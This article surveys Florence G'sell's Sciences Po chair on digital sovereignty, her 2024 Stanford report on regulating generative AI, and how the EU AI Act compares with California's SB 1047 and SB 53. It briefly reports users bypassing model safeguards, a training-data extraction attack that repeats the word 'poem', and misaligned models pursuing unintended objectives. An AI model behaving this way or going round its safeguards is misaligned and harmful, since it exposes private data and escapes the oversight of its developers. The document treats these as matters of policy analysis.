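# The Sciences Po Chair on Digital, Governance and Sovereignty and its research on AI governance

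## What the chair was and what it did, 2019 to 2025

The Chair on Digital, Governance and Sovereignty was a programme of research and public events at the School of Public Affairs of Sciences Po, the social-science university in Paris. The law professor Florence G'sell held it from 2019 to 2025. Its policy briefs, interviews and conferences dealt with how states, and the European Union in particular, can govern technology that foreign companies largely build and run. Artificial intelligence was one of its subjects, along with online platforms, personal data, digital money and the structure of the internet. G'sell's best-known work on AI is a long report on governing generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code). Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center published it in 2024.

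A French research chair is closer to a project than to the permanent professorship that "chair" usually means in English. A university gives a named professor a theme and a budget, often with outside funding, and the professor runs research and events on that theme. When IMT, a group of French engineering and business schools, launched its Good in Tech chair with Sciences Po in September 2019, it named two professors as directors and listed the backers, including the insurer AG2R La Mondiale and the food company Danone. A chair can also have an end date from the start. Vergnolle (2026) describes a French chair on content moderation as a research project that ran from January 2024 to June 2026.

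Much less is on record about how G'sell's chair began. Her tenure started in 2019, which is presumably when Sciences Po created the post, but none of her published biographies explains why the university wanted it or who paid for it. The funding matters because the programme studied the regulation of technology companies, which are obvious candidates to sponsor such work. The missing information is not evidence that sponsors influenced the research, but readers cannot rule that out in the usual way, by checking a list of sponsors.

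The staff is nearly as hard to reconstruct. G'sell is the only person her biographies connect with running the chair, and most of the people who wrote or spoke for it held posts elsewhere. Another chair in the School of Public Affairs had a larger organization. According to GreenDealNet's *European Chair for Sustainable Development and Climate Transitions*, two committees govern that chair with the help of a team, and the school shares it with Sciences Po's school of international affairs. Judging by its output, G'sell's chair looks more like a small platform that commissioned and hosted outside researchers than a laboratory with its own staff.

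G'sell graduated from Sciences Po, took a doctorate in private law at the University of Paris I, joined the Paris Bar and passed the *agrégation*, the national competition through which France recruits law professors. Her early research was in tort law (the law of compensation for harm), judicial systems and comparative law, according to *Florence G'sell*, a profile from Singapore Management University, one of several institutions she works with. She then moved to digital law, working on the regulation of platforms, the legal problems of blockchain and the metaverse, and digital sovereignty. Much of her later work compares European and American rules. In 2022 she wrote a report for the Council of Europe with Florian Martin-Bariteau on what blockchains mean for human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

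Throughout these years she was a professor at the University of Lorraine, in eastern France, and held the Sciences Po chair in addition to that post. Stanford Law School's *Florence G'sell* shows that by 2024 she was also a visiting professor at Stanford. A text by G'sell from 2023 or 2024 may therefore belong to the chair, to Stanford or to neither.

### Digital sovereignty

"Sovereignty" in the chair's name refers to digital sovereignty, the capacity of a state or the EU to set and enforce its own rules in the digital field and to limit its dependence on foreign technology. Many people find the term vague. In *European Technological Sovereignty* (2022), the French think tank Renaissance Numérique treated it as a rhetorical tool that lacks a definition, and complained that people often confuse digital sovereignty with digital policy.

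G'sell gave her own account a few weeks later in *La question de la souveraineté numérique* (2022), an interview published by Souveraine Tech on 11 February. Beforehand, she had typed "sovereignty" into a search engine, and the first suggestion was "digital sovereignty", ahead of national, popular and food sovereignty. She thought the word now expresses a worry in everyday use, because globalisation has left people feeling dependent, sidelined or intruded upon. "Food sovereignty" in this sense means being able to eat properly from local production.

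She contrasted that loose usage with the constitutional one. Under article 3 of the French Constitution of 1958, national sovereignty belongs to the people, who exercise it through their representatives and by referendum. On this view, being sovereign means first of all being able to vote. She did not think this ruled out a digital sense of the word, but she wanted people to keep the democratic meaning in mind.

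As a lawyer, she had long understood digital sovereignty as the state's power to assert its law in cyberspace, the subject of an article she published in September 2020. Lawyers have debated that problem since the 1990s, and the large transnational platforms revived the debate because they can escape some national laws or choose the ones that suit them. By 2022 she had concluded that law was not enough. She asked how a country could make others respect its values and legal principles if it had to buy its advanced technology from American or Chinese companies. She therefore saw digital sovereignty as essentially a matter of technological independence, which requires an industrial strategy and is work for economists, engineers, entrepreneurs and politicians more than for lawyers.

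This is a real shift, but not obviously a correct one, because a state can have either half of the concept without the other. A state with no large technology companies of its own may still regulate foreign ones if they want its customers badly enough, and Europe's record with data protection is the usual example. A state could also have a thriving technology industry and fail to regulate it. G'sell's argument needs the further premise that dependence on suppliers weakens a regulator, for instance because it cannot credibly threaten to exclude a company whose services the economy needs. That seems plausible for cloud computing or advanced chips, but less so for a social network.

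Some later scholarship has gone further in G'sell's direction. *Digital Disintegration*, a study of AI and geopolitics, uses its title to describe a world in which governments form "techno-blocs" to control key inputs such as advanced semiconductors and to shut others out. It defines strategic digital sovereignty as authority over core digital infrastructure, often through selective alliances with companies and other governments. This definition doesn't include voters, who were G'sell's starting point.

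She was not asking for the state to have unlimited digital powers either. When asked in the same interview whether Estonia's highly digital administration was a model, she recalled SAFARI, a French plan from the early 1970s for an automated system of administrative files and a register of individuals. France's 1978 data protection law followed, and at first it restricted public files much more than company files. G'sell doubted that the French would want government departments to share and cross-check citizens' data widely, though she saw the appeal of not having to report a change of address several times.

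Three EU laws recur in her work and the chair's. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, governs what organisations may do with personal data. G'sell described it as a remedy for the worst effects of "surveillance capitalism", or making money from tracking people, and pointed to its ban on automated decisions in certain circumstances. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the duties of online platforms and other intermediaries towards users and regulators. A questioner in the French Assemblée nationale summed it up as a law that makes platforms answerable and places demands on their algorithms and recommendations. The AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) places it at the centre of the EU's claim to be a trailblazer in the field.

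When G'sell gave her interview, the DSA and the AI Act were still drafts. She called them necessary but said it would be a mistake to expect them to solve everything. She described the belief that new rules can settle nearly any problem as a very French failing, and perhaps a European one. She expected the old arrangement, in which the state supervises and companies comply, to give way to forms of governance in which users share power. She left open what those forms would be, suggesting perhaps more decentralised technology or a different balance of power inside the big platforms.

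### Briefs, interviews and debates

The chair published short policy briefs by outside researchers, interviewed academics, put out calls for papers and held public discussions. It also held an annual conference in December 2023. This work covered a wide range of topics, including digital money, which the economist Christian Pfister discussed in an early filmed interview that G'sell mentioned in February 2022. Pfister thought that stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of an ordinary currency, were a danger to fragile states. If people in a country start paying with tokens that follow another state's currency, their government may lose part of its monetary and financial independence, which is the same worry that arises over relying on foreign suppliers.

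Jennifer Cobbe, a researcher in the computer science department at Cambridge, wrote a brief against "technochauvinism", the habit of seeing digital technology as the answer to a wide range of social problems. Sciences Po's *Technochauvinism*, which announces a discussion with her, sets out two of her arguments. The first is that calling a technology "better" than people at some task is a subjective judgement that deserves critical examination. A program that sorts job applications faster than a recruiter, for example, is better by the measure of speed, which somebody chose. The second is that many of the problems people hope to solve with technology have social and economic origins, and the technology comes out of the same circumstances, so it may well have the same problems.

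The second argument is a good reason to be suspicious of technical remedies, but it does not show that they fail. A tool from an unequal society can still relieve some of the inequality, and one has to check case by case whether it does. The discussion, moderated by the philosopher Daniel Andler, was part of a graduate conference on law and technology at Sciences Po's Law School, so the chair's audience extended beyond the School of Public Affairs.

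The most technical brief, by Johannes Thumfart in November 2023, took nearly the opposite approach and proposed building legal limits into military AI itself. His model was the speed assistance in modern cars, which reads road signs, checks the car's position against a database of speed limits, and warns the driver or corrects the speed. Thumfart wanted similar systems, which he called "autonomous systems of normative control", for partially autonomous lethal weapons and for AI in military logistics. They would alert a commander when a planned action looked disproportionate or a selected target looked like a civilian, and would block some uses outright, above all wars of aggression and the use of weapons against peaceful protesters at home.

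Thumfart thought the alerts would need both machine learning and explicit rules, while much simpler mechanisms based on location data could do some of the blocking. He argued that arms manufacturers could adopt the systems voluntarily as an industry standard without waiting for a treaty, and he urged European producers to take the lead instead of leaving the market. He still insisted that states should keep trying to regulate military AI and that nobody can hand moral or legal responsibility to a machine. He also recognized that a manufacturer might abuse the idea by citing the built-in controls to justify selling weapons to authoritarian regimes.

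The comparison with cars is helpful, but it also shows the difficulty. Public authorities have already set a speed limit for each road, but nothing comparable identifies wars of aggression in advance. Location data can show that a weapon has crossed a border, but an army acting in lawful self-defence may cross one too, and a government that starts an illegal war would normally control the settings. A block could work if the exporter set it beforehand and the buyer could not remove it. The buyer would then depend on the exporter's judgement about which wars are lawful, which is the kind of loss of sovereignty that G'sell had described. The alerts seem more workable because they leave the decision to a commander, who may be wrong but can be held to account.

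Guillaume Tusseau, a professor of public law, contributed a paper on digital constitutionalism in the same month. The term covers attempts to apply constitutional ideas, such as fundamental rights and limits on power, to the digital world, where a private company may hold the power. Outside the chair, Tusseau discussed Edoardo Celeste's book on internet bills of rights with Celeste and Marketou in *Autour de l’ouvrage d’Edoardo Celeste, « Digital Constitutionalism »*. G'sell had addressed the same problem in her 2022 interview, using the example of Facebook and Twitter suspending Donald Trump's accounts while he was president. She said Europeans tend to think that independent bodies such as courts have a better claim than companies to decide what people may say online. She later wrote on digital authoritarianism for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*.

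In autumn 2023 the chair also issued two calls for papers, one on Europe's competitiveness in AI and one on the fragmentation of the internet, meaning its division into national or regional parts with different rules or technology. Both topics closely fit G'sell's account of sovereignty. The first relates to her industrial question, and the second to a possible drawback of sovereignty, since the more states enforce their own rules online, the less uniform the internet becomes. It is unclear whether either call led to published papers.

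Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School, whose book *Digital Empires* compares the American, Chinese and European ways of regulating the digital economy, was the guest at an online discussion in November 2023. She had earlier coined the term "Brussels effect" for the adoption of EU rules by companies or governments outside Europe. Her work counters G'sell's pessimism about regulating without an industry, since the effect depends on Europe's customers and does not require European technology giants. But Bradford has since become less confident about Europe's position, and in Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026) she judged that its regulatory leadership had peaked. Her judgment makes relying on rules alone look riskier than it did in 2023, though it does not prove G'sell right about industry.

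The chair continued its interviews into 2024, publishing one that June with Samuele Fratini on the different models for putting digital sovereignty into practice. By September, Aix-Marseille Université's reading list *Dossier bibliographique E DELIB* (2024) included the interview alongside journal articles and book chapters. This is a small sign that scholars elsewhere used the material.

### After 2025

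G'sell's biographies differ on whether she still holds the chair. The Singapore profile lists her as the current holder, although it also includes an article from September 2025. ENS-PSL's *Dr Florence G’sell*, from the École normale supérieure in Paris, and Stanford University's *Florence G'sell* both list her as leading it from 2019 to 2025. The Stanford profile deserves the most weight because it includes a book from May 2026, which makes it the most recent of the three. The Singapore wording is probably left over from an earlier version, unless her term ended in the last months of 2025.

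She is now on leave from Lorraine and leads Stanford's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies as a visiting professor. She also belongs to the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure. The institute's executive director also runs the technology hub of Sciences Po's school of international affairs, according to CircleID's *Constance Bommelaer de Leusse*.

It is unknown what became of the chair, as there is no public sign of a successor, a new name or a formal closure. At about the same time, Sciences Po built up a larger institute in the same field. In March 2025 Sciences Po (2025) advertised for a secretary general for this Open Institute for Digital Transformations, which is part of a ten-year project with money from the French national research agency and eight partner institutions. Sciences Po's *Open Institute for Digital Transformations* lists AI, algorithmic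 inequality, disinformation and the future of democracy among the institute's subjects, several of which the chair also covered. The university has not publicly linked the two. The chair most likely lapsed when its only known holder left, as fixed-term chairs do.

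## Regulating under Uncertainty: the report on generative AI

In *Regulating under Uncertainty*, G'sell (2024) surveyed the rules that governments and companies had adopted or proposed for generative AI, and asked how a government should regulate a technology whose dangers it cannot yet measure. Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, not the Sciences Po chair, published the report in August 2024. G'sell still held the chair at the time but wrote the report as director of the center's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies.

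The project began in spring 2023 with a practicum, a course in which about thirty Stanford students worked on policy for emerging technologies. G'sell then took the subject to a seminar on 5 March 2024, a month after EU ministers had approved the AI Act. She planned to use the drafting of the Act as a case study and to compare the European and American approaches, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024). The revised edition of the report, updated to September 2024, runs to about 460 pages.

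G'sell is the only named author, but a large team did much of the research. One contributor, Zeke Gillman, analysed seven countries as well as the international initiatives. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center thanks the Project Liberty Institute, a non-profit founded by the American businessman Frank McCourt, for the support that made the report possible. Readers therefore know who paid for the report, but not who paid for the chair's work.

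### What the survey covers

The report starts with how companies make generative AI. A developer first trains a general-purpose model (also called a foundation model) on huge amounts of data, much of it from the web, and then adjusts it with smaller datasets and human feedback. Other companies build products on these models, so they and their customers depend on training they did not control and often cannot inspect. Few organisations can afford to train a general-purpose model. In 2023 industry produced 51 notable machine-learning models and universities 15, according to Stanford figures that G'sell cites. As a result, the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that governments would have to regulate.

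Some of the risks of generative AI are technical. Models produce false statements that sound confident, and users can bypass the models' safeguards. Researchers got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data by telling it to repeat a word such as "poem". Other risks come from misuse, such as fraud with imitated voices or sexual deepfakes. G'sell also covers the use of personal data and copyrighted works in training, market concentration, job losses and energy demand. She points out that AI companies publish much of the research on the risks while withholding information that outsiders would need to check it.

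Companies have developed safety practices. They filter training data, attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red teaming"), put hidden marks in AI-generated images, and write policies on when a model is too risky to release. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share such methods. G'sell hesitates to call any of this self-regulation, since the commitments are voluntary and not independently checked. But she thinks company practice can later become law. In June 2023, Stanford researchers graded developers against the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, and she took their results as a sign that the drafters had borrowed from companies' existing practices.

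She is wary of companies that ask for regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licences for the most capable models, and that same month he hinted that OpenAI might leave the EU because of its rules. A large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one, so a market leader may want licences for reasons other than safety.

Most of the report is about law, and the longest part deals with the EU and the AI Act. The United States had no general AI statute, so G'sell's team examined older law, above all copyright. American courts decide whether copying is "fair use" by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. AI companies argue that training a model transforms the works it draws on. Authors and artists answer that companies copy entire works for profit and then sell tools that compete with them.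 The team didn't predict which side would win, because the result could vary by tool and claimant.

Elsewhere, the team found that policies varied widely. Singapore published practical guidance, the United Arab Emirates preferred supervised live trials ("regulatory sandboxes"), and Brazil and Canada were drafting laws that borrowed from the AI Act. International bodies issued many declarations but imposed few obligations. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding AI treaty in May 2024, but it gives each country wide latitude in how it treats private companies. No binding international rule limited what a model could do or how much computing power a developer could use to train it.

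### From voluntary pledges to state control

G'sell places national policies on a scale according to how much the government controls. She puts the American approach under President Biden near one end and calls it "encouraged self-regulation", in which the government asks companies to make commitments. In July and September 2023, for example, leading AI companies made a non-binding promise to the White House to watermark AI-generated content.

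The European Union is in the middle. Its AI Act is binding but contains elements of co-regulation. Companies, independent experts and civil society groups help write codes of practice for general-purpose models, and a developer can follow a code to show that it complies with the Act.

China is at the far end, which G'sell calls "command and control". A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise the public must register it with the regulators. Providers must also train their systems to produce as little prohibited content as possible, including content that violates "socialist values".

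The scale is a good introduction to the subject, but it works better for sorting individual rules than for sorting countries. It combines how binding a rule is, who writes it and what it is for, which are separate matters. Chinese and European law both bind companies and both require labels on some AI-generated content. They differ most in purpose, since the Chinese rules also serve to control political speech. American policy was not entirely voluntary either. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set AI priorities for federal agencies, also used the Defense Production Act to make some developers report to the government. G'sell's placement of countries also shifts a little. Her summary puts the United States at the hands-off end, while her conclusion treats Britain as the clearest case of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

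Approaches in the middle of the scale are open to what economists call regulatory capture. G'sell warns that companies can use their greater technical knowledge to shape jointly written standards in their own favour. The risk is highest where the technology changes fastest, because officials there rely most on what companies tell them.

### Five observations

One of the report's five closing observations concerns whether to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, or the models themselves. Google had recommended regulating uses, sector by sector. G'sell thinks rules for models are particularly important, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. But a law on models has to define them, and she finds the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model broad and vague. Regulators also need a way to identify the most powerful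 models, and in 2024 they were using the amount of computing power that went into training because they had no better measure.

She also wants far more transparency, and regards the model cards in which developers summarize their models as only a beginning. She argues that both developers and outside experts should test models before release for bias, performance and serious risks. She also cites Neel Guha and colleagues, who examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing and concluded that each can miss the harm it targets. They doubted that one regime could deliver transparency, privacy, accuracy and fairness at once.

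G'sell thinks enforcement will matter at least as much as legislation. Rules written in advance can't keep up with the technology, so officials will have to keep explaining how existing rules apply to new cases. That requires staff who understand AI, and they are scarce and expensive. This may be the most practical of the five points, since an agency without such staff would struggle to apply any rule on her scale.

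Her remaining observations are about who controls the technology. Private companies build almost all generative AI models, and she suggests that "massive public investment" may be necessary for anyone without a profit motive to build the most advanced ones. She doesn't say how much investment or what public developers would do differently, and their models could have the same weaknesses as those built by companies.

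Open models, which anyone can download and modify, offer another way to spread control. Meta's Llama was the leading example in 2024. G'sell thinks such models could prevent the kind of domination by a few firms that occurred in search and social media. But criminals can modify them too, and neither the developer nor a government can do much once a model is released. She asks legislators to weigh the benefits against the risks and does not say which are greater.

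### Acting before the evidence is in

The report's central argument is about when governments should regulate, since they may block useful technology if they act too early and miss the chance to steer it if they wait too long. G'sell concludes that governments "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information before they act".

The claim is hard to dispute in that form, because no government ever has perfect information. It has force only if delay closes off options that early action would have kept open. The report contains decent evidence that it does. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, and it is hard to remove what a model has already learned. American regulators have ordered companies to delete algorithms built on illegally collected data, but retraining one of the largest models from scratch is close to unaffordable, and techniques for making a model "unlearn"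 something often fail.

But laws can also be hard to undo. G'sell's own example is the GDPR, which predates ChatGPT and fits generative AI badly, so companies and users are unsure what it requires. Her argument therefore shows that waiting has drawbacks, but it can't show that any particular rule is worth having. It is most convincing for measures that produce information or that a government can easily reverse, such as outside testing and hiring experts.

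Other researchers have tried to specify more precisely what early action should look like. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel and Trond Arne Undheim, argues for rules that change with the technology instead of one-off requirements. Reuel and Undheim concede that this could leave companies uncertain about the law and give them more room to influence it. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute for research on law and AI, argue that governments should aggressively adopt the safety policies that do little to hinder innovation. Bullock (2026) also wants governments to start building the institutions they would need to handle much more advanced AI later. These claims are narrower than G'sell's and easier to defend, but they offer less guidance on safety measures that would significantly hinder innovation.

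The value of early action depends heavily on the worst outcomes, and G'sell was cautious about those. She reports a May 2023 statement in which Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and many scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, found the idea ridiculous, and that Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation thought it distracted people from the harm a few corporations were already doing.

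G'sell concluded that an AI system able to do a wide range of tasks need not be self-aware or have goals opposed to human interests. She wrote that the likelihood of losing control of advanced AI was disputed and that there was little research on it. She found agreement only on the need to build up knowledge and procedures.

The point about self-awareness is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere in the report, G'sell explains that a "misaligned" model may pursue objectives other than the ones its designers intended. If it were capable enough, such a model could do great damage without being self-aware or hostile. Her caution is also in tension with her argument about timing, because she gives existential risk as a reason not to wait. The two positions are compatible, since even a small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify precautions, but she doesn't say how large that chance must be.

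She returned to the problem on 28 October 2024, at the center's panel on the report. In remarks reported in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*, she asked whether policymakers should wait until scientists agree on the risks or can assess them in detail. She called this "a complicated dilemma" and did not resolve it.

She illustrated the danger with a case much smaller in scale than extinction. According to The Stanford Daily's *Leaders in policy and tech call for balanced AI regulation* (2024), she described a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service offering AI companions. She said that some details were still unclear but that the death showed the need for proactive regulation. A single case with uncertain facts is weak evidence, but her report had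 already listed emotional dependence on chatbots among the risks.

The other panellists mostly agreed that some regulation was necessary but had different concerns about it. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, compared AI to social media, where he thought weak regulation had allowed serious harm to young people. He added that Congress had achieved little on technology in more than 25 years. Janel Thamkul, deputy general counsel at Anthropic, supported transparency and public feedback but warned that too much caution could block beneficial uses. Nate Persily, the Stanford law professor who co-directs the center, also took part.

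Gerard de Graaf, the EU's digital envoy in San Francisco, argued for a single law. He said that predictable rules build consumers' trust and that a company in Europe can follow the same rules in all 27 member states, while American companies face a different set in each state. This is an advantage, but it also makes getting the law right more important, because any mistake would apply in all 27 countries.

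### Howell's alternative

Three days after the panel, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024). Howell started from the same problem as G'sell and reached a very different answer, though her paper was not a reply to G'sell.

Bronwyn Howell bases her argument on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. People can manage a risk because they know roughly what could go wrong, but under uncertainty they do not know the possible outcomes. Howell thinks risk management suits older software, which engineers designed to be precise and predictable. Generative AI produces endlessly varied output, and people use it within societies that nobody fully understands either, so she argues that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that no one can foresee. She concludes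 that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that governments should concentrate on putting it right afterwards and limit any rules they do need to specific uses.

Her main proposal is insurance. Pearson, in *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, quotes her suggestion that regulators consider a fund, possibly international, to compensate people for unexpected harms. She compares the present to the early days of cars, when refusing to travel without a guarantee of safety would have prevented progress.

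G'sell and Howell both start from the fact that nobody can predict how people will use a general-purpose model. G'sell therefore wants rules for the model itself, whereas Howell infers that rules made in advance will miss the harms that matter.

Howell is right that a list of known risks can't protect anyone from an unknown one. But many of the harms that worry G'sell are already known, including voice-cloning fraud, sexual images of children and dependence on chatbots, and uncertainty about other harms is no reason not to address these. Some precautions also help with harms that nobody predicted. A duty to report incidents, for instance, helps officials notice them.

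Compensation does little for a person who has died, and no fund could compensate for a catastrophe on the scale that Altman and Amodei warned of. Insurers also have to estimate losses to set premiums, so deep uncertainty makes insurance harder as well as regulation. The history of the car doesn't clearly favour Howell either, since governments eventually required driving licences and safe brakes alongside insurance. Her proposal looks better as an addition to rules made in advance than as a substitute for them. G'sell has made proposals on liability and insurance too.

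### What has changed since 2024

Parts of the survey are now out of date, especially the technical chapters. When G'sell was writing, the free version of ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5, and she discussed AI agents, which plan and act on their own, mainly as an emerging concern. Several of the national policies she described have also changed or disappeared.

The biggest reversal was in the United States. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered agencies to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. "Encouraged self-regulation" described one administration's policy more than a lasting American model. A president can issue an executive order quickly, which is useful under uncertainty, but the next president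 can revoke it just as quickly.

By contrast, South Korea's parliament, which was still considering a bill when G'sell finished the survey, passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it imposes further duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It therefore covers both uses and models, as G'sell had recommended. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, which gives officials some time to learn before they penalize companies.

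China has kept its approach and added new rules. Since September 2025, it has required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, the first version to mention AI, took effect in January 2026.

G'sell had also expected Canada and Japan to move towards binding rules, with Canada borrowing partly from the AI Act. Canada's bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it is mainly meant to promote the technology and contains no penalties. Outside South Korea, fewer countries have so far followed the European example than seemed likely in mid-2024.

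## The EU AI Act: negotiation, comparison with California, and application

South Korea has partly imitated the AI Act, but most other countries have not. The Act contains two sets of rules that work differently. The older set, which dates from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, sorts AI systems by what people use them for. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that the proposal attached stricter rules to higher levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for a low score. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, are legal, but before selling a system the provider must check its training data, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements. At the next level, providers must mainly be open about their systems, for example by making clear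 that a chatbot is a machine. Most other software, such as a spam filter, carries minimal risk and almost no duties.

That scheme had no obvious place for a model that can both write a poem and screen a job applicant, so the legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document how they built and tested them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from some of this paperwork. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

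Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) counts about 25 models that had passed the threshold in 2025.

### The dispute over foundation models

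The Sciences Po chair took up these rules while governments were still disputing them. In November 2023, Giulia Geneletti interviewed the German law professor Philipp Hacker for the chair about proposals to regulate foundation models in layers. That May, in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (Hacker, 2023), he had recommended three layers to the German parliament: minimum standards for every foundation model, strict rules only for high-risk uses, and a requirement that companies along the supply chain cooperate.

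Spain, which was chairing the talks among EU governments, favoured a different tiered approach, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. France and Germany objected, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Both countries had young companies that built such models, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Agence Europe reported that the two countries, joined by Italy, then asked for "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical sheets on their models, with some leeway on sanctions, while the binding law dealt with uses. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) described how this disrupted a graduated approach on which the negotiators had been making progress.

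The deal of 8 December 2023 gave each camp something. It kept binding duties for models and Spain's stricter tier, now called systemic risk. France, Germany and Italy got a code of practice, which developers could use to show that they comply with the law but which did not replace it. Some governments were unhappy enough to consider reopening the talks, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. Four of them could have been enough to block the text, but they let it pass.

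All of Hacker's layers are recognisable in the deal, with the systemic-risk tier on top. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023), published two days later, he thought the direction was right but called the bottom layer's minimum standards "toothless" because they amounted to little more than transparency and copyright. The criticism is fair, because the developer of a model just under the systemic-risk threshold has to describe its tests, but the general-purpose rules do not require it to run any particular safety test. If somebody uses the model for hiring, the high-risk rules apply to the finished product, whose maker may know much less about the model than its developer.

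### SB 1047 and what replaced it

The chair's second analysis of the Act compared it with SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. *California's SB1047 vs EU AI Act* (G'sell, Gillman and Ayer, 2024) appeared on 28 October 2024, the day of the Stanford panel with Scott Wiener, the bill's author. Stanford lists the piece as a Sciences Po blog post, so it is chair work by people who also worked on Stanford's generative AI report. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed the bill on 29 September, after California's legislature passed it with large majorities in August.

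The AI Act and SB 1047 differ most in scope. The AI Act covers recruitment software and school tests as well as the largest models, and it applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that make it. SB 1047 covered only large models and a short list of disasters, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a comparison by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, criticises the bill because it "only addressed humanity-ending disasters". That is an exaggeration, since a $500 million cyberattack would not end humanity.

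Within its narrow scope, SB 1047 required more than the AI Act. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not release a model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Operators of large computing clusters also had duties, including checking who their biggest customers were. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who had worked on the AI Act, told Euronews (2024) that the bill's rules for foundation models were much more detailed and looked like "a good update of the EU approach from 2023".

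Enforcement also differed. The Commission supervises general-purpose models directly through its AI Office, while national authorities deal with most other AI systems. In California, the attorney general would have enforced the bill in court. Wiener dropped his plan for a new state agency in amendments made in August 2024, which Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, attributes to industry advice. The final bill had a nine-member board instead. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that civil penalties would apply only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to people or property.

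California's fines would have been smaller as well. A first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing power to train. The AI Act allows fines on model developers of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if nobody has been hurt. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. However, the fine was not the main threat in California, because a court could also have ordered a company to stop and to pay damages.

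Newsom agreed with the bill's aims, but in the veto message quoted by GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, he objected that it covered only "the most expensive and large-scale models". He said this could give the public false confidence, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting, which the AI Act does through its four risk levels. Newsom was in effect asking for a law somewhat more like the European one, though it is doubtful that he would have signed it.

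A year later, on 29 September 2025, he instead signed SB 53, which the law firm Freshfields treats as a pared-back SB 1047. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. According to Haley Fine's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement, outside audits and ban on unreasonably risky releases. It mostly requires developers to disclose their practices and follow them.

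### One model under three laws

A company that trains a model from scratch with 5×10^25 operations exceeds the European threshold by a factor of five. The AI Act therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the company has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. In California, the same company would have had no duties under SB 1047, however capable the model was, because the bill's main threshold was 10^26 operations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

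For a model to be covered by SB 1047, its training also had to cost more than $100 million. The blogger thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that a modified version of a covered model counted as a new one if the modification took 3×10^25 operations (the final bill also required the modification to cost over $10 million). SB 53 keeps the figure of 10^26 operations but has no cost condition, and it counts operations used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training.

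| How the company trained the model | AI Act: systemic risk? | SB 1047 (vetoed): covered? | SB 53: frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^24 operations, from scratch | Only if the Commission designates it | No | No |
| 5×10^25, from scratch | Presumed | No | No |
| 5×10^25 spent on fine-tuning a model that SB 1047 covers, for over $10 million | Presumed | Yes | Yes |
| 2×10^26, from scratch, for under $100 million | Presumed | No | Yes |

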